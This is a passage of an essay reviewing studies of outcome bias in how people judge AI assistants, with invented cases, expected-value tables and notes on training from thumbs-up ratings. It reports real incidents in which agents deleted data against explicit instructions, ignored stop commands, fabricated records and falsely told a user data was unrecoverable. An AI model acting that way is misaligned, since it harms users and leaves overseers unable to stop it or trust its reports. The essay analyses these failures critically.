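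The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit models with and without an effect. The fairness ratings were about five times as likely if it made no difference whether the AI or the lecturer had decided, and about eleven times as likely if the favourability of the result mattered equally for both. The evidence linking favourability to every rating was overwhelming.

Some of that link is reasonable, because the fairness questionnaire covers the distribution of topics as well as the procedure, and a student who gets an unwanted topic may justifiably complain about the distribution. But students with better topics also rated the procedure as fairer, although it was the same for everyone. The procedure rating is the closest the study comes to a judgment of decision quality.

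Esch and colleagues did not control which students got good topics, and the students rated favourability themselves. A student who disliked the process for another reason might have rated the topic as unfavourable, which would produce the same link with the cause reversed. The students also never used an AI system. The finding is about a label on a fairly mechanical task, so it may not hold for an assistant whose behaviour the user can watch.

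### Results that the user helped to produce

The result of an assistant's action often depends partly on what the user does next. If an assistant drafts a refund request and the user sends it too late, the refund may fail for a reason unrelated to the draft. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, studied whether users blame the machine for such results.

They reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people searched a series of places with a simulated robot. The robot went in first and recommended whether to wear protective gear. The user then followed or ignored the advice, and entering a dangerous place without gear meant death in the game. The researchers had fixed the robot's sensor readings and recommendations in advance, so people working with the same version of the robot received the same advice and got different results only because of their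 own choices.

After the game, users rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on seven-point scales. One benevolence item was "The robot is concerned about my welfare." Gurney and colleagues compared these ratings with the share of correct choices each user had made, controlling for the version of the robot and how often the user had followed it.

Users who had made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent in both experiments. Each additional correct choice was associated with a rating 0.126 points higher in the first experiment, where 199 people made 24 choices each, and 0.100 points higher in the second, where 159 people made 45 each. A user with five more correct choices would therefore rate the robot about half a point higher for the same advice. Integrity ratings rose with correct choices only in the first experiment. Ability ratings rose only in the second,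 where the evidence was weak, but only 78 people in the first had completed the questions about ability.

This is a correlation in data that the researchers collected for another purpose. Some users may have paid closer attention to the robot's explanations, and so both made better choices and liked the robot more. Gurney and colleagues think it more likely that people who had done well felt good and let that feeling influence their ratings. They compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what happens by someone's character and overlook the circumstances. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. They also measured opinions of the robot's character, and a user can think an assistant kind without thinking it chose well.

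### Late results and more than one adviser

A user may not discover an assistant's mistake until long after it happens. If the assistant deletes a folder in March, the user may not miss it until June, after the assistant has done many other things. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied a small version of this problem in a naval battle game.

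The player commanded five aircraft and had up to seven minutes to defend one carrier and attack another. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend, and a second recommended how many to send to attack. The player made a decision every minute, and each decision changed the situation for the next. Parakh and Feigh compared what players did in the next game after a good final score and after a bad one. They analysed data from 26 people, who each played six games.

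Players changed their approach more after bad results than after good ones, much as the basketball coaches did. They often could not tell which decisions had caused a failure and tended to blame one of the two AI advisers, so their changes in the next game were only weakly related to what had gone wrong.

This is a different error from the one in the roulette gambles. The researchers had deliberately undertrained some of the advisers for the easiest games, so a bad score could be fair evidence against an adviser, but the players held it against the wrong one. The experiment had 26 participants, all of them video game players, so it cannot establish how common the error is. A team reviewing an incident with several AI agents faces the same difficulty, because the result alone does not show which agent to examine.

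### A robot that drew less blame for worse harm

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found the opposite of the usual pattern. They gave 513 people in the United States a short story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser to increase the yield. The fertiliser pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontracting company called Jarvis Ltd., or an AI robot that can make its own decisions.

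The story also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and how the season turned out. In a rainy season the fertiliser is heavily diluted and nobody falls ill, but in a dry one it severely pollutes the water and many people suffer serious health problems. Jarvis makes the same decision in both, so comparing them tests whether the result affects people's judgments. Each person read one of the twelve versions, with about 43 people per version, and rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

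What Jarvis knew mattered most, accounting for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained. People's ratings of wrongness also followed it closely. The outcome made no significant difference to blame overall, because its effects on the different versions of Jarvis cancelled out. When Jarvis had not known about the pollution, people blamed the human and the company more after the dry season, but the difference was not significant when Jarvis had known.

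For the robot, the effect of the outcome on blame was reversed, which Stuart and Kneer call the "inverse outcome effect". When the robot had known about the pollution, people blamed it less after the dry season, when many fell ill, than after the rainy season, when nobody did (p = 0.047). When it had not known, the difference was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.078). After the dry season, people also blamed the robot less than the human or the company.

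The evidence that people treated the robot differently is fairly strong. The test of whether the effect of the result depended on who Jarvis was gave a p-value below 0.001, although this dependence accounted for only about 4% of the variation. The evidence that the effect reverses for robots is weaker, because it rests on the two comparisons above, one just inside the usual threshold for significance and one just outside it. It's possible that the result did not increase blame for the robot and that chance made the ratings look reversed.

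Stuart and Kneer offer three possible explanations. When real harm occurs, people may look past the robot for a human who can properly be held responsible. They may also use blame to teach, correcting a robot that did something dangerous without causing harm but preferring to correct the human behind it after a disaster. Or they may want to make an example of someone, which works better with a human because unplugging a robot does not deter other robots. Stuart and Kneer prefer the first explanation but leave the question open. They did not ask people how much blame the farming company or the robot's makers deserved, so the experiment cannot show whether people blamed them instead of the robot.

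People also seemed to revise the facts in the robot's favour. In stories where the agent knew about the pollution and people fell ill, participants agreed less strongly that the robot knew than that the human did (p = 0.027). This difference did not appear when nobody fell ill. But the broader test of whether knowledge ratings depended on the combination of agent and outcome was not significant, so the difference may be due to chance.

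Several differences could explain why the investment experiments found the usual pattern. The principals were judging a defensible gamble, whereas readers of the fertiliser story were often judging an agent that knowingly polluted the water. People judge such an agent harshly whatever happens, so the result has less room to affect their judgment. The principals also decided payment rather than blame, and each had only one person to reward or penalise, while readers could imagine several people who deserved blame. Finally, the principals were judging a loss of their own, while the readers were judging harm to strangers.

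The date of the experiment seems a less likely explanation. In 2021 few people had used an AI that acted on its own, and participants may have imagined a robot from a film. But the puzzle experiment two years earlier found the usual pattern, although the reward there went to the person who delegated rather than to the machine. Only repeating the same story with a present-day assistant in place of the robot could show whether attitudes have changed.

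Other research on blaming robots is mixed. Stuart and Kneer write that Malle, Magar and Scheutz found in 2019 that people blame robots more than humans for certain costly decisions, but Stuart and Kneer's own data do not confirm this. Ismagilova cites a 2021 study by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan in which people generally blamed robots less than humans, but almost as much when they considered the robot autonomous. The robot in the fertiliser story could make its own decisions, and people still blamed it less after the harm.

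If the reversal is real, it matters for training AI systems on human ratings. Stuart and Kneer point out that a robot that learned from such blame would be penalised less when its risky actions did serious harm, and could come to prefer situations with a higher risk of harming people. A system that learned from ordinary outcome bias would instead be penalised for bad luck and rewarded for good luck.

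### No test yet of an assistant that acts unasked

No machine in these experiments clearly acted without being asked. Ismagilova's algorithm invested because the agent had handed it the decision. Gurney and colleagues' robot only gave advice, and Esch and colleagues' students had submitted their preferences and were waiting for a topic. The fertiliser story comes closest, because Jarvis starts using a new product, but the story leaves out whether the company had asked for the change, allowed it or forbidden it.

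A direct test would describe an AI assistant's action in eight versions, varying whether the user asked for it, whether it was sound or reckless, and whether it worked or failed. People would rate the quality of the decision separately from blame, trust and their willingness to let the assistant act again. No published experiment seems to do this.

Existing studies suggest that the outcome would probably shift people's verdicts on an unrequested action too, but not whether the shift would be larger or smaller than for a requested one. Furlough and colleagues' finding about autonomous robots suggests that people might blame an assistant more if it acted on its own initiative. Stuart and Kneer's preferred explanation suggests that after serious harm, people might instead blame the company that built the assistant or the user who gave it permission.

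## How sound initiative is punished and lucky recklessness rewarded

An officer who disobeys an order because the situation calls for something else takes the initiative at his own risk. In *Either a medal or a corporal* (1989), Lipshitz asked officers in the Israel Defense Forces to evaluate four versions of one military case. In two versions the decision maker obeys his orders, and in the other two he disobeys them because he ought to act differently. Each choice succeeds in one version and fails in the other. The versions were otherwise identical, but the officers considered the successful decisions more justified.

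The officers judged obedience as well as disobedience, so the finding is not specific to people who act on their own. The disobedient officer is also an awkward model for an assistant, because an assistant that breaks an explicit order acts recklessly even if, like him, it is right about what the situation needs.

Lipshitz and Barak, in *Hindsight wisdom outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions*, set out to test whether results affect evaluations more when norms conflict than when they are clear. Unrequested actions often involve such a conflict, because the user wants things done but also wants to be consulted. If the hypothesis is right, settings that state exactly what an assistant may do should weaken the influence of the result. Lipshitz and Barak also expected failure to affect evaluations more than success. Ismagilova's results for investors do not support this, since their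 bonus for success and penalty for failure were about equal.

### A bad bet that paid off

In October 1986, during heavy rain in northeast Oklahoma, the US Army Corps of Engineers had to decide whether to release water from Keystone Dam. Releasing it would certainly cause minor flooding downstream, while holding it risked major flooding if the rain continued. The Corps held the water, the rain continued, and communities downstream flooded badly. The Corps was heavily criticized, but Mowen, in *Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome*, thinks the decision was probably correct given the information available. He wrote a fictional version for two experiments that varied the odds and the result separately.

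In the first, 85 students on evening MBA courses imagined living below a dam. Its manager could release water early and flood 400 homes for certain, or hold the water, which would flood no homes if the rain stopped and 600 if it continued. In every version, he held it. The chance of more rain was 1 in 3, 2 in 3 or 4 in 5, depending on the version, so holding the water would flood 200, 400 or 480 homes on average. Compared with releasing it, holding it was a good bet in the first version, an even one in the second and a bad one in the third.

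Whether the rain continued changed all six of the students' ratings, including those of the decision and the manager's competence. The odds changed only their ratings of how angry they felt and what they would have done in his place. The decision was rated highest when the manager held the water despite the worst odds and the rain stopped. Mowen calls this the "hero effect". The evidence for it is thin, because the statistical test fell short of the usual threshold and the effect did not appear in the second experiment.

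The 109 adults in that experiment were recruited from church groups, a Kiwanis club and a community organisation. Releasing water early would now flood 300 homes, while holding it carried either a 1 in 3 or a 2 in 3 risk of flooding 600, an average loss of 200 or 400 homes. Participants whose imaginary home flooded read that they would have to pay about $25,000 themselves.

People rated the good bet and the bad bet about equally when the rain stopped, but rated the bad bet significantly lower when it continued. They judged the manager more competent when the rain stopped (8.09 against 5.62 on an index of two questions), and the odds made no significant difference to that judgment. Whether the rain stopped accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings of the decision.

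Mowen checked that participants had noticed the odds, and they had. In the first experiment, students who read about a flood would have held the water themselves only if the odds had favoured it, while those who read about dry weather would have held it whatever the odds. People seem to weigh the odds after a bad result but not after a good one. In Case B, where the assistant deletes unopened folders, people would fail to weigh the odds on the 70 nights out of 100 that end well.

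Mowen's experiments are a better test of how people judge sound and unsound bets than of how they judge initiative. Managing the dam was the man's job, and holding the water might look more like waiting than acting. The participants were also playing a role.

Workplaces may reinforce the habit of judging by outcomes. Marshall (1993), in *Assessing the Impact of an Outcome Bias and an Order Effects Bias*, cites a 1985 analysis of 116 articles about sales staff that identified the emphasis on outcomes over behaviour as a pervasive problem. Salespeople often cannot control the outcomes their managers rate them on.

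### When luck passes for safety

A lucky success can also affect what people do next. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define near misses as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. They argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures, because managers treat near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards, so the risk they feel differs from the risk they would calculate.

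Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied hazards including a hurricane and a storm threatening an oil rig. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and make riskier decisions. The paper also explains when a near miss leads to action instead of complacency, so how an incident log describes a lucky escape may matter.

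If an assistant deletes folders three times with the odds of Case B, there is a 34% chance that nobody misses anything. A user who counts these as three successes might then let the assistant delete more, although the next deletion would still have an expected value of −5.3 hours. The near-miss studies are about people's own choices about hazards, so they do not show that users will relax an assistant's permissions, but the temptation is similar.

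### Regret about acting and about holding back

People also seem to blame action more than inaction for bad results. In a problem that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1982, Mr Paul considers switching his shares to another company but decides against it, while Mr George does switch. Both learn that they would have been $1,200 better off if they had done the opposite. According to Gilovich (1994), 92% of respondents thought George would feel more regret.

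Kahneman and Tversky explained this by saying that doing nothing seems more normal than acting, so it is easier to imagine George having left his shares alone. Feldman and Albarracín's *Norm theory and the action-effect* describes the effect as one of the most widely cited and replicated in research on regret, and examines how social norms contribute to it.

The effect may reverse when inaction stops seeming normal. Bet On It's *Regret and the Status Quo* quotes a 2002 paper by Zeelenberg and colleagues, who propose that people expect action after a bad result, so someone who then does nothing and suffers another loss should regret the inaction more. By this reasoning, users might forgive the failed rebooking in Case A, where the airline had already cancelled the flight, more readily than the same failure after an unprompted change to a working itinerary.

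Timing may matter too. Gilovich and Medvec argued in 1995 that regret about an action is sharper at first but soon fades, while regret about inaction lasts. Kahneman thought these lasting regrets were mostly wistful and not very troubling. The three tried to settle the disagreement in *Varieties of regret*, whose joint studies found that regrets about action mainly produce "hot" emotions such as anger. A user who presses thumbs down minutes after a failure is probably recording that kind of emotion.

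These studies concern people's regret over their own decisions. A user judging an assistant is judging a choice the assistant made, though perhaps with the user's permission. The studies give a reason to expect users to judge failed initiative more harshly than failure to act, but they did not measure users' judgments.

### What users hold against assistants

Unasked help can count against an assistant before anyone knows how it turned out. In two experiments by Harari and Amir (2025), reported in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, full-time workers in the United States read a short story about preparing a presentation. They then rated "self-threat", the feeling that something calls their competence or independence into question. One item was "This helper makes me question my competence."

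In the first experiment, with 761 people, unasked help from ChatGPT scored 2.70 for self-threat, compared with 2.37 when the worker had requested it. Unasked help from a human colleague was about as threatening, at 2.83, but requested help scored only 1.83. The second experiment, with 571 people, used a fictional assistant built into PowerPoint that responded to a request, offered help and waited, or produced a draft presentation without asking.

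| What the assistant did | Self-threat | Willingness to accept help |
|---|---|---|
| Responded to a request | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| Offered and waited | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| Produced a draft unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Unasked help was not significantly less threatening when the assistant stopped to offer it than when it went ahead and produced it. The effects were small, with the three versions accounting for about 2% of the variation in self-threat. Harari and Amir also measured people's stated intentions, not their use of a real assistant. They chose the presentation because it shows a worker's competence, and people may care less when an assistant rebooks a flight.

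The stories did not say whether the help was any good, so the experiments provide no evidence about outcome bias. They do suggest that an unrequested action can start with a lower rating. If so, a drop of the usual size after bad luck would leave more of these actions with a thumbs down.

A good result does not always satisfy people, either. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. In one task, OpenClaw drafted and sent an email to a professor. On average, the students rated its success at 3.70 out of 5, their trust at 3.10 and their wish for it to ask first at 4.65. All 20 complained that it had sent the email without checking with them. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where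 the user accepts the work but regrets that the agent acted without authorisation.

In the planning task, OpenClaw acted without being asked when it saved a schedule as a file, and it didn't mention having done so. Eight of the 20 students were surprised by the file, although the schedule was useful. The email is a poorer example of an unrequested action, because the task was to have the agent draft and send it. One student acknowledged having told it to do so, but still thought there should have been a safeguard because he might have wanted to add or remove something.

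Pochampally and colleagues think the students reacted as they did to the email because it couldn't be recalled and someone else would see it, though they acknowledge that the tasks differed in several other ways. The email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so doubts about its quality may have added to the discomfort. Like Oh and colleagues' participants, who lost trust when an assistant broke a rule with good results, the students did not judge by the result alone. But the experiment never varied the result, so we can't tell from it how much more they would have minded if the professor had replied angrily.

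*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analysed 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 4,367 that described an agent carrying out a task in a way the user did not expect. These posts contained 6,623 failures. The agent worked outside the task in 7.5% of the failures, took a consequential step without asking in 4.2%, and asked when it should have gone ahead in only 1.2%.

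These figures are shares of complaints and don't measure how often assistants fail. Mittal and colleagues deliberately left out success stories, so a reckless action that pleased its user would not appear in the data. People are also more likely to post about frustrating experiences. The collection is evidence about the kinds of overstepping that annoy users, but it can't show how often they welcome overstepping that works.

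Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate short scenarios based on the posts. The users rated bypassing a security control at 4.24 out of 5 for seriousness and asking unnecessarily at 1.93. They thought the most serious kinds of failure were the hardest to notice. A user who judges an action by its results will call it a success if they have not noticed the harm.

People who had experienced a failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious than people who only thought it plausible, and they were more willing to delegate again. One participant described discarding everything the agent had changed and redoing a fix himself, yet rated the failure "slightly serious". This pattern resembles the complacency that follows a near miss, but it may also be that people who had suffered badly stopped using agents and never joined the study, or that those who remained had learned how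 to limit the damage. Every scenario described a failure, so the results can't show whether people judge the same action differently after good and bad outcomes.

### Forbidden actions and failed bets in real cases

*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes three failures. In the first, an investor was building a prototype in 2025 with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had written key constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives and created 4,000 fake user records. It also falsely told him that the lost data could not be recovered.

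This was reckless initiative that failed, and the breach of the user's limits is enough to show that it was reckless. A reviewer should judge the fake records and the false statement separately from the deletion, since both would have been wrong even if the deletion had done no harm. Deleting the data was just as bad a decision even though the data turned out to be recoverable. The deletion would have been less risky if the agent had known about a backup, but its claim that recovery was impossible suggests it was not relying on one.

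In the second case, a researcher at Meta gave OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it, "don't take action until I tell you to". It began deleting messages in bulk, ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone, and continued until she ended the process by hand. According to Huang, the agent's memory system had dropped her instruction to wait.

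Knowing that the agent lost her instruction helps engineers see what to repair, but she had still forbidden the deletions, and she repeated the point when she told it to stop. If every message it deleted had been junk, she might have thanked the agent for a tidy inbox, although it had broken the same instruction. Lucky results like this rarely lead to an incident report or a news story, so published cases are a poor guide to how often forbidden actions turn out well.

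The third case is harder to classify. An Amazon coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage at AWS, the company's cloud business. Huang argues that the engineers had authorised the tool to help with coding, but nobody had authorised it to judge that this was the right fix. He mentions no instruction forbidding the action, though. If the tool's permissions did cover it, whether the decision was reasonable depends on how likely an outage was and how long it could have been expected to last, given what the tool could have checked. The fact that an outage happened and lasted 13 hours is not enough to establish either.

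An unrequested action that turns out badly may have been reckless, or it may have been a reasonable repair with a small chance of going badly wrong. If Mowen is right, the Keystone Dam decision is an example of the second. The Corps had the authority to hold the water and plausible reasons for doing so, and its critics based their case mainly on the flood.

Huang complains that companies supervise agents one operation at a time, so a log can show 47 approvals without showing where they were leading. He favours having the user approve a desired end state before the work starts. Reviewers can apply that standard and still ignore luck, because the user set it before the outcome was known. But they should judge connected steps as one action, since each step may look harmless on its own.

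### Adding up the thumbs

Developers can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to tune an assistant, so errors in individual verdicts can affect its later behaviour. Suppose every user presses thumbs up (+1) when an unrequested action works and thumbs down (−1) when it fails. The rebooking in Case A then averages 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.90, and the deletion in Case B averages 0.70 − 0.30 = +0.40.

**Case C (invented).** A shop refuses a refund. The user has given the assistant standing permission to handle refund appeals, and it files one without asking. The appeal has a 30% chance of succeeding, which would be worth 20 hours of the user's work, and a 70% chance of failing, in which case the user loses 1 hour to correspondence. The expected value is 0.30 × 20 − 0.70 × 1 = +5.3 hours.

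The average thumb for Case C is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40.

| | Chance of success | Gain if it works | Loss if it fails | Expected value | Average thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, rebooking | 95% | 3 hours | 10 hours | +2.35 hours | +0.90 |
| Case B, deletion | 70% | 1 hour | 20 hours | −5.3 hours | +0.40 |
| Case C, refund appeal | 30% | 20 hours | 1 hour | +5.3 hours | −0.40 |

An assistant tuned to repeat actions with a positive average would keep A and B and drop C. Over a hundred occasions of each kind, A and B together would lose the user 295 hours, while A and C would save 765.

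Thumbs are a misleading measure because they don't reflect the size of the gain or the loss. If an action succeeds with probability p, its average thumb is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above one half. If success gains G hours and failure loses L, the expected value is positive only when p is above L / (G + L). That threshold is 77% for Case A, 95% for Case B and 5% for Case C. The two rules agree for every p only when the gain and the loss are the same size. Otherwise thumbs favour actions that usually bring a small benefit but occasionally do great harm, and they discourage long shots that lose little when they fail.

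Mowen suggested that managers who foresee how others will judge them may likewise pass over an option with a high expected value but a low chance of success for a safer, less valuable one. A manager can at least explain the choice to a superior. An assistant trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would file fewer appeals, and users would have little chance to object because they can't rate an appeal it never made.

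These figures show an extreme, because real users do not judge purely by results. Suppose instead that some verdicts follow the result and the rest correctly follow decision quality, giving every deletion a thumbs down and every appeal a thumbs up. Case B then keeps a positive average, and Case C a negative one, only if more than about 71% of verdicts follow the result. In the laboratory, where people knew the odds, the result usually shifted ratings by much less than that would require. But users of an assistant seldom know the odds, and even Mowen's participants, who did, rated good and bad bets alike after a success.

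The outcome also depends on who gives ratings. If users rate every failure but only one success in ten, a hundred rebookings receive about 10 thumbs up and 5 thumbs down, while a hundred deletions receive 7 and 30. The assistant would then drop the deletions, but it would nearly drop the rebookings too, and the appeals would do worse than before. Unnoticed failures have the opposite effect. If users haven't noticed the harm from half of the harmful deletions when they rate them, and so rate them as successes, Case B's average rises from +0.40 to +0.70.

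### Verdicts in proportion to the gain or loss

If users instead score each action by the hours it saved or lost them, the average score approaches +2.35 for Case A, −5.3 for Case B and +5.3 for Case C. These are the expected values, so the average scores rank the three actions correctly even though each user judges only the result. Good and bad luck cancel out over many cases, as long as each score reflects how much was at stake.

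A single score is still misleading. One refund appeal has a 70% chance of a negative score, and one deletion has a 70% chance of a positive one. The total for ten appeals is negative only if all ten fail, which has a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Ten deletions have the same chance of a positive total.

Users usually can't measure hours this exactly, but a coarse scale may be enough. Suppose each hour counts as one point and scores are limited to between −3 and +3. Case A then averages +2.7, Case B −0.2 and Case C +0.2. The averages for B and C are close to zero, but all three have the right sign.

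Rare disasters remain a problem even with proportional scores. An action might save 1 hour 999 times in 1,000 and lose 5,000 hours the other time. Its expected value is about −4 hours, but there is a 90% chance that the first hundred uses all go well. If they do, the scores would make the action look excellent, and only an estimate of the odds and stakes could reveal the danger.

Tests of assistants can also leave out the stakes. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes 64 phone tasks in which an assistant receives no instruction. It sees the time, the place, the state of the phone and a log of the user's past behaviour, and must act, ask or stay silent. When the simulated user arrives at the office in the morning, for example, the assistant might order coffee, propose it or do nothing. Chen and colleagues found that 80% of the failures by Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model,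 came from misjudging whether to step in.

This comes closer to scoring the decision than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down does, and luck matters less because every run starts from the same saved state of the phone. But the main measure for these tasks is the share the assistant completes successfully, so an unwanted coffee would count the same as a far more serious mistake. The test also checks the assistant against a user profile it never sees, so an assistant could draw a reasonable conclusion from the log and still fail because the profile contradicts it.

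Chen and colleagues' rules penalise an assistant that goes ahead after the user has said no. Proportional verdicts need a similar rule, because a forbidden rebooking would still score +2.35 hours on average, and an assistant tuned on that score would learn to ignore the prohibition. Every breach should carry a separate penalty, whether or not the user catches the flight.

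## When the result may fairly count

### What a single result can reveal

People who cannot see why an assistant acted have good reason to look at what happened next. Baron and Hershey's experiments demonstrated outcome bias, but they write that a judge who knows only the outcome can reasonably suppose at first that a disaster such as a space shuttle accident followed from bad decisions. They think judging by results is most useful when the decision maker knows far more than the judge, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead.

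An invented example shows how much one result can reveal. A user has just installed an assistant and allowed it to rebook cancelled flights. Half of all such assistants are careful and fail at 5% of rebookings, while the other half are careless and fail at 30%. The user doesn't know which kind this one is, and its first rebooking fails.

Of 200 hypothetical users in this position, 100 have a careful assistant, and 5 of them see a failure. The other 100 have a careless assistant, and 30 of them see a failure. So 30 of the 35 failures, or 86%, come from careless assistants. The other 165 users see a success, and 70 of them, or 42%, have a careless assistant. One failure raises the chance that the assistant is careless from 50% to 86%, while one success lowers it only to 42%. It takes about six successes to cancel out one failure.

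A user who reacts more strongly to a failure than to a success is therefore not necessarily biased, but this holds only because failures are rare here. Refund appeals like the one in Case C usually fail, so a win is stronger evidence about the assistant's skill than a loss. If a skilled assistant wins 30% of its appeals and an unskilled one wins 5%, a single win raises the chance that the assistant is skilled from 50% to 86%. A single loss lowers it only to 42%, so one lost appeal is a poor reason for a thumbs down.

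The starting estimate also matters. If earlier tests had shown that 1 in 20 of these assistants is careless, one failed rebooking would raise the chance that this one is careless to only 24%. A user who ignored the tests and concluded the chance was 86% would be overreacting, even though the failure is evidence of carelessness.

### What changes when there is a log

Suppose now that a careful assistant always checks, before booking, that the new connection leaves enough time, while a careless one checks only half the time. Whichever assistant made it, a rebooking fails 5% of the time if it was checked and 55% if it wasn't, so careless assistants still fail 30% of the time overall.

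As in Case A, a success saves 3 hours and a failure loses 10. A checked rebooking saves 2.35 hours on average, and an unchecked one loses 4.15. The table shows what the user should conclude from the result alone and from a log that records whether the assistant made the check.

| What the user knows | Chance the assistant is careless | Expected value of this rebooking | Expected value of letting it rebook again |
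|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | +0.73 hours | +0.73 hours |
| Only that it worked | 42% | +1.46 hours | +0.97 hours |
| Only that it failed | 86% | −2.76 hours | −0.44 hours |
| The assistant checked (either result) | 33% | +2.35 hours | +1.27 hours |
| The assistant did not check (either result) | 100% | −4.15 hours | −0.90 hours |

If there is no log and the assistant's action fails, there is a 79% chance that the assistant skipped the check. The user can reasonably conclude that the decision was probably bad, so a thumbs down is fair.

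If the log shows that the assistant checked, the failure is not evidence of carelessness, because checked rebookings fail equally often for careful and careless assistants. The decision was worth +2.35 hours, and the chance that the assistant is careless falls to 33%. The user should trust it more than before it acted, even though the traveller missed the connection. If the log shows no check, the decision was bad even if the traveller arrived early. A user without the log would have counted the early arrival in the assistant's favour.

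All this assumes that the log is complete. A log might show that the assistant looked up the connection but not whether it misread the arrival time. A failure is then some evidence that it did. The more a log leaves out, the more the result can fairly count. An assistant's own explanation is a poor substitute for a log. Replit's agent, for example, falsely told its user that the deleted records were unrecoverable.

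### This decision and the next one

After a failure with no log, the user should think this rebooking was probably a bad decision, but that alone does not settle what to do next time. The table also shows that letting the assistant rebook again now has an expected value of −0.44 hours, so the user should make it ask first. That precaution is sensible even if the user isn't sure the assistant did anything wrong.

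A user may also need to restrict an assistant that has done no harm. When the log shows a missing check, letting the assistant rebook again loses the user 0.90 hours on average, however well the first trip went. If the log shows that the assistant checked, a bad result should not change its permissions.

People can also learn the odds from results. In Baron and Hershey's delegation experiment, a red card was a sign that the mystery deck held more red cards. The researchers stress that this learning helps only across a series of similar decisions.

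Suppose three of the assistant's first five checked rebookings fail. Three or more failures in five would happen about one time in 860 if the risk were really 5%, and about 16% of the time if it were 30%. The user should suspect that the 5% figure is wrong, perhaps because the airport is slower than its timetable suggests. The first rebooking was still a good decision if 5% was the best estimate available that night. But an assistant that keeps assuming 5% after those failures is ignoring information it has, and the same choice may now be reckless.

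None of this justifies the ratings of Baron and Hershey's roulette gambles, where a win or a loss gave no information about the quality of the decision. Outside the laboratory, a drop in the rating after a bad result usually mixes reasonable inference with bias, and the more complete the assistant's log, the more of the drop is bias.

### When judging by results works best

Tomasik (2013), in *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?*, asks which kind of judgment leads to better behaviour in the long run. He writes about reducing suffering and argues from invented cases, but he borrows from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does.

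In one of Tomasik's cases, Mariko's family fishes for a living, and she kills the fish quickly so that they don't suffocate. One time in a hundred she misses, and the fish may suffer more than if she had left it alone. Tomasik scores suffocation as 0, a clean kill as +1 and a miss as −1, so quick killing averages 0.99 − 0.01 = +0.98. If people praised and blamed Mariko purely by results, they would sometimes blame her unfairly, but she would still learn to keep doing the right thing.

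Judging by results, such as scoring an assistant by the hours it saves or loses, works only if praise and blame match the size of the good or harm and there are many repetitions. Tomasik contrasts such cases with the Cuban missile crisis, which Noam Chomsky argued was very likely to end in nuclear war. The fact that there was no war is weak evidence about whether the leaders chose well, and nobody can rerun the crisis many times to find out.

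Learning from results can also be pointless when people already know the odds. In another of Tomasik's cases, someone can toss a fair coin that sends one chicken to a factory farm on heads and saves two on tails. Tossing is the better policy, even after a run of heads. In practice such a run would discourage the tosser, so Tomasik thinks people should praise the policy and not the individual tosses.

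He therefore recommends judging by results for small, frequent actions where failure isn't serious and estimating the odds isn't worth the effort. Expected value is the better standard when good information about the odds already exists, when there will be few attempts, or when a failure would be disastrous. On this view, a user can judge an assistant's file names or newsletter sorting by whether they prove useful, but needs to estimate the odds when judging its decision to delete folders or move money.

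Tomasik also warns that people can adjust their estimates of the odds to reach the conclusion they want, whereas results are harder to distort. This is a serious worry when a company reviews its own assistant, since it may be tempted to decide after each failure that the risk had been small. Results over many cases can be used to check these estimates. If reviewers put the risk of failure at 5% for each of a hundred actions and 20 of them failed, the estimates were almost certainly too low.

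Some of his reasons for sparing people the consequences of bad luck do not apply to machines. He compares moral judgment with pay, using the example of an employee whose project will produce between $100,000 and $300,000 of value. A commission of half would pay between $50,000 and $150,000, but many people would prefer a guaranteed $90,000, though it is less than the average commission. People also get discouraged when they choose well and are unlucky, especially if someone who chose badly is praised for a lucky success. An assistant does not need a steady income, and there is little reason to think it gets discouraged in this way. The stronger reason for ignoring luck when judging an assistant is that doing so makes the judgment more accurate.

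### Moral luck

So far the result has counted only as evidence. Many people think it also matters in itself, because someone who causes harm has something to answer for even if the choice was reasonable. Philosophers discuss this as "moral luck", a term Bernard Williams introduced in 1976, expecting it to sound like a contradiction in terms.

In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) imagines a truck driver who accidentally runs over a child. If the driver was entirely without fault, he will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. Philosophers use Williams's term "agent-regret" for this feeling. If he had failed to have his brakes checked and this contributed to the death, he will blame himself for killing the child. Had no child run out, he would have blamed himself only slightly for the brakes, even though his negligence would have been the same and he had no control over where the child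 was.

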